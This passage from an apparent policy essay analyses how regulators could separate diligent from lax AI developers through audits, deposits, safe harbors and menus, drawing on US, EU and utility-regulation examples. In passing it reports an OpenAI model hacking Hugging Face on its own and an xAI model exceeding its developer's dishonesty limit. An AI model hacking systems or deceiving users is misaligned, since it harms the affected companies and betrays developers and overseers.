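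Some of the four companies may still be diligent. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that the old version created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them would have meant slowing down while competitors kept going. A diligent developer might drop such a promise because keeping it alone would put the company too far behind. A safety policy can also help a company sell its products. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports the view of its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. If a policy attracts customers, the revenue offsets part of its cost whether or not the company follows it, so a lax developer will want one too.

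Delaying a release seems harder to fake, because the company gives up revenue. CSET counted Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot as an installment cost. A larger example came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model and gave selected partners access to strengthen their defenses. The general public waited nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes Fable 5 as a model of the same class with guardrails.

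This sequence fits Anthropic's stated reason of giving defenders a head start. It would also fit a company that wanted publicity for its most impressive model while it finished a version to sell, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments. How much a developer loses by waiting also depends on its position. Even a lax company loses little by holding back a model that is behind its rivals'. Government restrictions can also cause a wait, which is then not evidence about the developer's own choices. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes official restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department lifted at the end of June.

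A regulator would learn more from what happened during the delay. Anthropic could give evidence of its effort by showing which tests it ran in those nine weeks and what it changed as a result, but this would require an audit.

### Why silence can be bad news

Developers can also disclose evidence directly. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, nearly everyone with evidence will disclose it voluntarily. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace has low lifetime costs, where a sensible buyer wonders what the salesman left off the chart.

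Applied to AI developers, the argument needs four premises:

1. Each developer knows how safe its systems are.
2. It can prove this for free, and it can't fake the proof.
3. The regulator knows that the developer has the proof.
4. Every developer wants to look as safe as possible, and everyone agrees on what counts as safer.

Suppose five developers cause expected harm of 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 a year. The regulator knows these five figures but not which figure belongs to which developer. It gives each developer obligations that cost as much as the harm it expects from that developer.

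| Step | Regulator's estimate for a silent developer | Who gains by coming forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36, the average of all five | The developers at 12 and 24 |
| 2 | 48, the average of the remaining three | The developer at 36 |
| 3 | 54, the average of the last two | The developer at 48 |
| 4 | 60 | Nobody |

Only the worst developer stays silent, so the regulator can identify it by its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. In theory the regulator doesn't have to wait for it to happen, because it can announce that it will assume the worst about any developer that offers no proof.

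### Where the argument fails for AI

Because proof of safety is expensive, some developers stay silent even though they are safer than the worst. Suppose developers' expected harm is spread evenly between 12 and 60, and proof costs 6. Those below 48 will prove their expected harm, while the rest stay silent and the regulator treats them as averaging 54. A developer at 50 stays silent because proof would cost 6 and save it only 4. If proof costs 24 or more, nobody discloses and the regulator learns nothing.

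Verification may require a developer to reveal secrets as well as pay fees. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that the information needed to show that an AI system is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Even a developer that protects its model weights very well has a good reason not to describe how. In the study of the White House commitments, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights, and the average score was 17%. Some of the 11 may have had poor security, and others may have had good security that they kept secret, so a regulator that assumed the worst about all of them could be wrong about some.

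Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could attest to a claim without sharing the evidence behind it. This would protect secrets from competitors, though the auditors would still see them.

Developers may also not know how safe their systems are. Suppose half of them have no usable results, and the regulator can't tell which half, so a silent developer may have nothing to show. If expected harm is again spread evenly between 12 and 60, and proof is free, developers that know their figure is above about 40 will stay silent. The regulator can't distinguish them from the uninformed developers, so it will treat every silent developer as if its figure were about 40.

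The regulator can remove some of this protection by making basic tests part of the standard track, so that every developer can be presumed to have results. It could also require developers to disclose whether they ran a test, even if they keep the outcome private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends disclosing whether and how developers have stress-tested the safeguards on models they use internally. It warns that developers may be reluctant to publish results that show weak safeguards. A regulator that knows a stress test took place can draw conclusions from a missing result.

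Safety also has several dimensions, and a developer can disclose only those on which it does well. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Savine, in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, notes that the Defense Department then designated it a supply chain risk, and that federal agencies were to phase out its products within six months. The Information's *AI Agenda* (2026) reports that the designation followed Anthropic's request for assurances about how its technology would be used. By Savine's account, Anthropic had loosened its safety policy three days before the dispute became public. The expensive refusal is good evidence that Anthropic cares about how others use its models, but much weaker evidence about how thoroughly it tests them. A regulator can learn from a developer's silence only if it asks about each dimension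 separately.

The last premise, that every developer wants to look as safe as possible, can fail when developers are racing each other. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning helps others protect themselves, but dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Advanced laboratories have a bigger lead to lose, so they stay silent more often.

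Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory giving the warning is at least 50% likely to be advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 20 and a less advanced one loses 10. The cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100.

| Benefit of warning to the laboratory | Advanced laboratories that warn | Less advanced laboratories that warn | Warnings after which the rival speeds up |
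|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 30 | 15% | 22.5% | 75% |

A regulator that pays for warnings gets more of them, but each one is also more likely to speed up the race. Studying only the warnings would not reveal this, because the share from advanced laboratories is half in both rows. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce how often a public warning makes a rival speed up. He also shows that voluntary warnings reduce the risk on balance if a laboratory's only motive for warning is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. This may no longer hold if the regulator pays for warnings.

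The disclosure argument still works for narrow questions, such as whether a developer ran a named test on a named model before release. The developer knows the answer, and an auditor can easily confirm it without publishing anything. If the standard track requires developers to keep the records, everyone also knows that the proof exists, so a regulator can reasonably assume the answer is no when a developer refuses to show them. Proving broader claims about safety effort requires a deep audit, and the regulator has to make it worthwhile for diligent developers to ask for one.

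### A limit with an escape clause

Halac and Yared study rules of this kind, in which someone can choose freely up to a limit and ask for an audit to go beyond it. Their model covers division managers who want larger budgets than headquarters would like, and governments that want to overspend. Germany's fiscal rule, for example, allows the government to exceed its deficit limit after a natural disaster or similar emergency, but parliament must approve both the excess and a plan to reduce it.

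Under this rule, applied to a regulator and firms, the regulator gives a firm the amount that is right for it if the audit supports its request, and punishes the firm if not. Audits in the model are always accurate.

Auditing every firm is never the best policy, however cheap audits are. The regulator could offer every firm the smallest amount that any firm deserves, without an audit. Those with the weakest claims would accept, and the regulator would save the cost of auditing them. Auditing the largest requests also deters the unaudited firms from exaggerating their claims, because they would be caught if they asked for more than they deserve.

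When audits are somewhat more expensive, it can be better to audit only firms in the middle and save the cost of auditing those at the top. But a firm in the middle could then avoid an audit by claiming to belong at the top. To prevent this, the regulator has to commit to giving audited firms more than their true figures warrant, even after the audit has revealed those figures. Halac and Yared find that a regulator that can't make that commitment should use the escape clause whenever it audits at all.

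A developer that only wants lighter obligations is a special case in their model. It takes everything it can get without an audit, so there is no point in offering a choice below the limit. The rule then reduces to two tracks:

1. Every developer starts on the standard track, without a deep audit.
2. A developer that wants lighter obligations asks for a deep audit of its safety effort.
3. If it passes, it moves to the lighter obligations for a year.
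4. If it fails, it stays on the standard track and loses whatever it put up when it applied.

When a developer requests verification, it receives the relief only after passing, unlike in the track with random audits. Several AI bills propose opt-in certification, which follows the same principle.

### Who should pay for a requested audit

In Halac and Yared's model, a regulator that can carry out its threats should pay the whole cost of any audit a firm requests. A firm with a false claim won't request one, because the audit would expose it, so a fee would only discourage firms with true claims. If the regulator won't punish anyone after an audit, a fee may help deter firms with little reason to request one.

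Auditors of AI developers make mistakes, which gives the regulator another reason to charge for verification. Suppose the relief is worth 30, a deep audit costs 1, and d and a are still 0.8 and 0.05. The table shows a developer's average gain from requesting verification.

| Payment for the audit | Diligent developer, with effort | Either developer, without effort |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator pays | 8.5 | 6 |
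| The developer pays the cost of 1 | 7.5 | 5 |
| The developer pays a fee of 7 | 1.5 | −1 |
| The developer deposits 10 and gets it back if it passes | 8 | −2 |

If the audit is free or sold at cost, a lax developer will apply in the hope of passing by mistake. A one-in-five chance of gaining 30 is worth 6, far more than the price of the audit. A fee above 6 would deter the lax developer but take most of the diligent developer's gain. The deposit works better because the diligent developer almost always gets it back, which makes it a reducible cost in Quek's sense. It must be at least 7.5 to deter the lax developer. The regulator should therefore pay for the audits that developers pass, and developers that fail should lose much more than the audit costs.

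A deposit also limits repeated attempts. If a developer that makes no effort can keep applying and the auditors' mistakes are independent, it will need five attempts on average to pass. Paying 1 each time, it would spend 5 to gain 30. With a deposit of 10, it would lose 40 on the four failed attempts.

Requested audits use more auditors than random ones. Take again 8 diligent developers and 12 lax ones, with audits costing $1 million each.

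| Scheme | Loss from failing an audit | Audits a year | Yearly audit bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits, large penalty | 200 | 1.5 | $1.5 million |
| Random audits, small penalty | 40 | 7.5 | $7.5 million |
| Audits on request, deposit of 10 | 40 (the deposit and the relief) | 8 | $8 million |
| Audits on request, sold at cost | 31 (the fee and the relief) | 20 | $20 million |

Random audits save money only because the penalty is large. With the same 40 at stake, they cost almost as much as requested ones. They are much cheaper if the law allows a penalty of 200. Otherwise, the regulator loses little by auditing every applicant, since the $8 million cost is small compared with the $160 million that the eight diligent developers spend on effort. The regulator would still have to find enough auditors.

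Requested audits also require less trust in the regulator. Halac and Yared note that anyone can check whether a requested audit took place, while it is hard to verify that a regulator drew names at the promised odds. A rush of applicants also does less harm when audits are requested, because it creates a queue, whereas under random audits with a fixed staff it can stop the menu from separating developers by their safety effort.

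But a queue can drive away the developers the regulator wants. If the audit takes three months out of the year, the relief is worth 22.5 and the diligent developer's gain falls from 8 to about 0.9. If it takes four months, the diligent developer won't apply. The regulator could grant the relief provisionally during the audit, but a developer that made no effort would get three months of relief before failing. To deter that, the regulator would have to raise the deposit from 7.5 to 15. The diligent developer would again gain about 8, though the regulator couldn't recall anything an applicant had released during the audit.

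## Rewards and obligations available in current law and proposals

Few schemes that governments have adopted or proposed for AI developers are menus. The most detailed federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), assigns duties by a developer's size, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly do the same. Developers have a real choice under the European Union's code of practice, under state bills that offer certification, and under the agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Whether a choice can separate diligent developers from lax ones depends mainly on what is shown in the last column of the table.

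| Scheme | Does the developer choose? | What does it gain? | What does the check cover? | What does a lax developer lose by choosing as a diligent one would? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in certification (SB 813 and later bills) | Yes | Some protection from lawsuits | The certifier's own standard | The cost of applying, if it fails |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Simpler proof of compliance and lighter supervision | Whether it follows the code | Little, unless the Commission investigates |
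| FRONTIER Act | No | Nothing | Its safety framework and, for the largest, whether that framework is adequate | It has no choice to make |
| State frontier laws | Only what to promise | Nothing for promising more | Its published documents and incident reports | A fine, if someone proves a broken promise |
| White House Joint Commitment | Yes | Goodwill | Internal controls, through outside audits | Nothing specified |

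### Certification in return for legal protection

In 2025 the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, under which the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and it would have helped developers defend lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year, but Fathom, a nonprofit that supported it, has promoted later bills that also offer legal protection in exchange for certification. The private bodies are now usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

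A safe harbor is legal protection for those who meet a stated condition. This one closely resembles verification on request, because the developer has to pass a check before it gets any protection. Both attract lax developers if applying takes little money or effort.

The developer would also choose its certifier, which creates another problem. Suppose the protection is worth 30 to either developer and each applicant deposits 10, which it loses if it fails. A strict IVO fails 80% of developers that made no effort, so a lax applicant expects to lose 2. A lenient IVO fails only 30% of them, so the lax applicant expects to gain 18. The diligent developer would gain 8 by making the effort, so it too does better by making none and going to the lenient IVO. A single lenient IVO is enough to stop the menu from revealing effort, however good the others are, so the state has to watch the worst certifier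 more closely than the average one.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and adds further duties for models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice, published in July 2025, or by other adequate means. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

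By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its remaining duties. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The European Commission has said that it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. Companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and have to explain how their own measures meet the Act. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Its power to fine these providers began on August 2, 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The 7% that Fryer objects to applies to other parts of the Act.)

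This is the nearest thing to a screening menu in force anywhere, but it directs scrutiny at the wrong developers. Under a screening menu, the regulator would audit developers that claim to be making an effort, whereas a company that makes that claim by signing the code can expect fewer questions. A lax developer therefore has a reason to sign, and it faces the same maximum fine whether it signs or not.

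The signatures seem to support this, since nearly all the leading Western developers made the same choice. The exceptions also reveal little about safety effort. Meta's stated objections were legal, and xAI accepted the safety chapter but later released the coding model that exceeded xAI's own limit on dishonesty. The code may still raise standards by making clear to companies what the Commission expects, even if it doesn't sort them by safety effort.

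### Tiers that nobody chooses

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. It measures a company's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes those of its affiliates, so the company can't avoid a tier by splitting itself up.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
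| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit of compliance; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed IVO that reports at least every six months |

An earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had two tiers and no spending test. A company needed more than $50 million in yearly revenue to count as a frontier developer and more than $500 million to count as a large one. A well-funded laboratory without revenue would have had no obligations under this draft. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a laboratory has to publish model reports and disclose incidents, but it is exempt from the framework and audit requirements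 because the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending.

A developer's size may be a reasonable guide to how much harm it could do, but it is no evidence of how hard the developer works on safety. The two developers in the running example could easily be in the same tier.

The bill instead requires audits of every developer above a certain size. Yearly compliance auditors and IVOs would both get access to records, staff and systems. This is a defensible choice for the biggest developers. The bill defines catastrophic risk by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and when possible harms are that large, getting high effort from every developer can matter more than sorting them. The companies are also few. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor,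 Scott Franklin, as saying that the bill focuses on a "handful" of them. If continuous assessment costs several million dollars a year, as Brundage and colleagues estimate for their third assurance level, the total cost would be small next to the companies' spending, though the shortage of qualified auditors would remain.

The bill is less clear about what happens after a bad assessment. An IVO judges whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent IVOs could disagree about whether a developer meets that standard. If the IVO recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The developer can be fined for refusing access, failing to respond or misleading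 the regulator, and can be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking its own published framework. The list of finable violations doesn't include an inadequate level of safety, and the regulator would have to write separate rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict or suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that defied such an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The fine is a strong penalty for disobedience in an emergency, but it gives a developer no reason to do more safety work in an ordinary year.

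The bill deals with several of the problems with auditors that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat, although the developer still picks and pays its IVO. The IVO sends its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't keep it from the regulator. The regulator can order another assessment to check the findings. An IVO also loses its license if models it verified are found to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice.

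The bill gives the IVO, not the developer, immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception covers deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which the victim has to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may persuade cautious firms to take on the work. It also makes losing its license almost the only penalty a careless IVO faces.

The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The June draft went further, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that its ban on state rules would have lasted three years. Relief from differing state rules could have been the reward for choosing an audited track, but the bill would give it to every developer, so it couldn't separate developers who put more effort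 into safety from those who put in less.

A small amendment would turn part of the bill into a menu by letting middle-tier developers volunteer for IVO assessment in return for relief from other duties. Assessment would remain compulsory for the largest developers.

Sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, but Congress hadn't enacted it by early December. A month after its introduction, one supporter was pushing for a committee session in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If this bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

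### State laws that let developers write their own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind the Californian law, which it says inspired the other two. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims.

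No developer above the threshold can opt out, but each one decides how much to promise, and in that sense the laws offer a range of options. They don't reward developers for choosing the demanding ones. A developer that promises twenty tests before each release can be fined for skipping one, so promising only five gives it fewer ways to break the law. Even a diligent company therefore has a reason to keep the legal document short and do the rest of its safety work outside it. Anthropic's separate, thinner document for the Californian law fits this pattern.

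A regulator can limit the problem by setting minimum requirements, as the FRONTIER Act would. It would have to offer developers something in return for promising more than the minimum. The existing frameworks would be convenient to build on, because a company that volunteered for an audited track could attach its extra promises to a document it already has to publish.

### The White House Joint Commitment

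On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four points cover internal controls on what models can do, staff with enough authority to oversee them, outside evaluation, and a board-level committee that reviews the company's progress.

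Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing its agreement with major AI developers. President Trump called the agreement morally binding and praised the industry's "self-policing". Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step toward self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, but noted that it leaves questions unanswered.

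All six companies signed, so the signatures don't distinguish between them. Each company's gain is hard to estimate. Signing pleased a president who opposes federal legislation and may have made such legislation less likely, but a company that didn't sign would have shared the second benefit.

Duball also writes that the signing coincided with a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before one of its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen company emails. An auditor could learn more about OpenAI's safety effort from such emails than from its signature.

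A voluntary promise can acquire legal weight later. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written for the law firm's clients after the Democrats' large gains in November, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. It also advises them to check that their commitments match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that promised controls it didn't have might therefore face awkward questions in 2027. If the questions came from someone with legal powers, the commitment would have some of the force of tied hands.

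### What a government could offer

The smallest workable reward in the running example was $21.3 million a year. Governments have four obvious things to offer in its place.

| Reward | Cost to the state | Value to a lax developer | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from liability | No spending, but victims may go uncompensated | High, and more than to a developer that makes the effort | Easy for future harms, difficult for past ones |
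| Faster approval | Staff for quick reviews | High if it is racing to release | Impossible once the model is out |
| Government contracts | Less choice of supplier | Depends on its sales to government | Fairly easy at renewal, slower if agencies rely on the model |
| Fewer reports | Less information | Modest, unless the reports would expose problems | Easy |

Liability protection is the only reward here that is almost certainly worth more to a developer that makes no safety effort than to one that does. In the example, the developer that makes no effort causes serious harm five times as often, so protection saves it five times as much on average, whatever share of the damage courts would have made developers pay. A cash reward is worth the same to both.

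Faster approval is a popular idea, but a government can only speed up an approval that it requires. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models wait for permission before an ordinary release. The FRONTIER Act calls for a report before or at release. Faster approval could still work for AI products in fields that already require licences, such as medicine. For a frontier model, the state would first have to create a delay and then offer to shorten it, which would make the standard track more burdensome for everyone.

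States could still use government contracts as a reward if the FRONTIER Act passed, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists state procurement rules among those the Act would leave alone. A state could give extra points in its tenders to developers that accept random deep audits. These points would be worth much more to some developers than to others, and a company that sells mainly to consumers might ignore them. Developers also have to believe that the government won't take the contracts away for unrelated reasons. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models, has probably made that harder to believe.

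Requiring fewer reports costs little and is easy to reverse, and the law already allows it. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers submit a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the regulator agrees to. A regulator could agree to a yearly summary for developers on an audited track. But a few reports cost far less than $20 million of safety effort, so this reward could attract only developers that already make the effort for other reasons and need compensation for the trouble of an audit. It would still be useful for identifying those developers.

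A practical audited track might combine fewer reports with a preference in public contracts and leave liability unchanged. The two benefits together might be worth less than $21.3 million to a company with few government customers. They could be worth far more to a company that sells a lot to government, and the audit rate would have to rise with their value.

### Fines beside the reward

If a government did assemble a reward worth $30 million a year, the audit rate multiplied by the loss from failing would have to be at least $37.5 million, given the audit accuracy used so far. The table shows the audit rate this requires if the only loss is the maximum fine for one violation and making no safety effort counts as a violation.

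| Law or bill | Maximum fine, in $ millions | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 | Impossible |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | 3 | Impossible |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 30 days | 30 | Impossible |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 90 days | 90 | 42% |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting a year | 365 | 10% |
| EU AI Act, company with revenue of $1 billion | 30 | Impossible |
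| EU AI Act, company with revenue of $10 billion | 300 | 12.5% |

The state fines are far too small. Even if California audited every developer every year, a $1 million fine could protect a reward of at most $800,000. If the state could also take back the whole reward, the developer would lose $31 million in total, which is still not enough. A prosecutor could try to prove dozens of separate violations, but a developer considering the track wouldn't count on that.

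Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine depends on how long a violation lasts. A developer that skips a promised test before a release might have committed a one-day violation, with a fine of $1 million, or one that continues until it runs the test, with a fine of perhaps hundreds of millions. A menu that relied on this bill would need a rule for which reading applies.

The European fine grows with revenue, so it works better on large companies than on small ones. A company needs about $1.25 billion in revenue before the maximum fine reaches $37.5 million. All these figures assume that regulators impose the maximum. If regulators usually settle for less, the required audit rates would be higher.

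An opt-in track can make up for low fines by requiring a large refundable deposit. A company that fails forfeits the deposit, so its loss doesn't depend on the general level of fines. A company that doesn't want to post a deposit can stay on the standard track.

### The case against safe harbors

Liability already gives some developers a reason to work on safety, and a safe harbor can take that reason away. Suppose courts on average make developers pay for half the harm they cause. The diligent developer expects to pay 6 a year in damages if it makes the effort and 30 if it doesn't. The effort costs 20, so it makes the effort, for a total of 26. The lax developer makes no effort and pays 30.

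Now suppose certified developers are immune, the regulator audits 10% of them a year, and failing an audit costs 200. A certified developer expects to lose 16 if it makes no effort and 21 if it does (20 for the effort and 1 from mistaken failures). The lax developer gets a certificate and saves 14. The diligent developer, which would have kept making the effort without the scheme, also gets a certificate and stops, so its expected harm rises from 12 to 60.

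Better audits fix this problem. At an audit rate of 18.75%, the lax developer gains nothing from a certificate, while the diligent one makes the effort at a total cost of about 22 and saves 4. The objection therefore applies to safe harbors with weak audits, but it is still serious, because a legislature can grant immunity in a day and may need years to develop enough good auditors. If the audits turn out to be weak, a menu that rewards developers with fewer required reports does much less damage than one that grants immunity.

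Another reply is that liability for AI harm is too uncertain to motivate anyone, so little would be lost by trading it away. Liability is indeed uncertain. According to Duball, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack that will test whether a developer is liable for what its model did on its own.

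But weak liability also makes immunity a weak reward. If courts make developers pay less than about 36% of the harm they cause, immunity is worth too little to cover the diligent developer's effort, so that developer won't apply for it. If courts make developers pay more than about 42%, the diligent developer makes the effort even without immunity, though offering immunity can still reveal which developer is diligent. Immunity by itself therefore adds effort only in the narrow range between those levels. A company may also value certainty for its own sake, which would lower the level of liability at which immunity becomes attractive.

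Partial protection from liability avoids some of the danger but isn't worth much. In the example, courts make developers pay an average of 600 for each serious harm. A certificate could reduce that to 500 before the diligent developer needed the threat of an audit to keep up its safety effort. The reduction would save it only 1 a year, about the price of a level 2 audit.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would move in the opposite direction by making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. If such a law made developers pay for all the harm they cause, protection from liability would become a much larger reward, worth 60 a year to the lax developer. With a penalty of 200, a safe harbor would then need an audit rate of 37.5%, twice the rate needed when courts award damages for half the harm.

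Lawsuits can also expose internal records, because plaintiffs can demand documents. A safe harbor that ends cases early would prevent both this disclosure and the damages. The legislature could preserve some disclosure by voiding the protection if the developer hid evidence from its auditor, and by letting plaintiffs see enough of the audit file to check whether it did.

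## What happened when regulators offered menus in other industries

Telephone, electricity and water companies have chosen from menus much like those in the theory, and thousands of factories and other workplaces have joined voluntary tracks that promised fewer inspections. Their record is relevant both to whether better firms chose the more demanding option and to whether choosing it improved them. Simply comparing members with other firms can't separate the two, because members may have been better before they joined.

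### A choice of price caps for telephone companies

In the early 1990s the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) capped what large local telephone companies could charge for connecting long-distance calls. The cap changed each year by the inflation rate minus an offset for the productivity gains the FCC expected. Companies could choose an offset of 3.3% or 4.3%. The larger offset meant lower prices, but it let a company earn more before it had to share profits with customers. A company that earned more than this threshold usually gave up half of the excess through lower prices the following year.

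This was a true screening menu. A company that expected its profits to stay below the threshold would give up revenue by choosing 4.3% and get nothing in return. A company that expected to cut its costs quickly could gain by choosing 4.3% and keeping more of its profit.

The FCC's *Price Cap Performance Review for Local Exchange Carriers* (1995) raised the offset and gave companies three options. By then the FCC had concluded that profit sharing weakened the motive to cut costs, because a company that gives up half of every extra dollar of profit has half as much reason to earn it. The FCC acknowledged that sharing had also protected customers in case the offset was badly wrong or a company's productivity was far from average. In 1997 it ended both the choice of options and the sharing, and set a single offset of 6.5% for every company, based on measured growth in the industry's productivity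 and changes in what companies paid for labor and materials.

The final offset, 6.5%, was nearly twice the lower of the two original ones. If that was about right, even the more demanding of the original options had been generous. A menu can sort companies correctly and still overpay all of them, so a regulator also needs an outside measure of what firms can achieve. The FCC no longer needed the companies' choices once it trusted its own measurements.

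### Paying for honest forecasts

Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, sets the amount that electricity and gas networks may recover from customers for their spending, but each company knows better than Ofgem what its network needs. Ofgem's *Electricity Distribution Price Control Review* (2004) reports that most companies wanted to invest more, though by widely differing amounts. Ofgem and its engineering consultants made three main visits to each company to examine its plans. Ofgem eventually allowed £5.7 billion of investment, about 48% above the existing level, according to its *Electricity distribution price control 2005-2010* (2004).

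Visits did not settle every disagreement, so Ofgem added a menu. Ofgem (2004) reasoned that when a company had justified its forecast poorly, a later underspend might come from a bad forecast rather than efficiency, but the company might also really need the money. Ofgem therefore let such companies spend more than they had justified but paid them less for underspending.

By 2015 this had grown into a full schedule, the information quality incentive, which covered electricity distributors for eight years. The Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015), a ruling on an appeal against part of the scheme, sets out how it worked. Ofgem estimated each company's efficient spending, which counts as 100 below, and the company submitted its own forecast. The forecast then determined three things:

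- **The allowance.** This was three quarters of Ofgem's estimate plus one quarter of the company's forecast.
- **The company's share.** A company that forecast 90 kept 65% of any underspend and bore 65% of any overspend. At a forecast of 130 the share was 45%.
- **An upfront payment.** This ran from a reward of 3.1 for a forecast of 90 to a penalty of 3.9 for a forecast of 130.

The table gives the company's total gain or loss for some combinations of forecast and actual spending.

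| Actual spending | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | **7.95** | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.5 | **1.7** | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | **−4.1** | −4.3 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | **−9.3** |

In every row, a company does best when its forecast matches what it actually spends. A company that expects to spend 100 and forecasts 100 gets an allowance of 100, has no underspend to share, and keeps the upfront reward of 1.7. If it forecasts 120, its allowance rises to 105 and it keeps half of the 5 it doesn't spend, but it pays a penalty of 1.8, which leaves 0.7. If it forecasts 90, it receives 3.1 upfront and then bears 65% of an overspend of 2.5, which leaves 1.5.

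Without the upfront payment, the same company would earn the most by exaggerating its forecast as much as it could, and a forecast of 130 would earn it 3.4.

The schedule also meets the single-crossing condition. If a company raises its forecast from 100 to 120, it loses exactly 1 if it will spend 100 and gains exactly 1 if it will spend 120. A company that expects to spend little wants to keep a large share of its savings, while one that expects to spend a lot wants to bear a small share of the excess.

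But the penalty for a false forecast was small, and almost nothing for a slight exaggeration. It equaled the square of the company's error, in points, divided by 400. The penalty was therefore 1 for an exaggeration of 20 points, 0.25 for 10 points, and about 0.06 for 5 points.

### What the companies forecast

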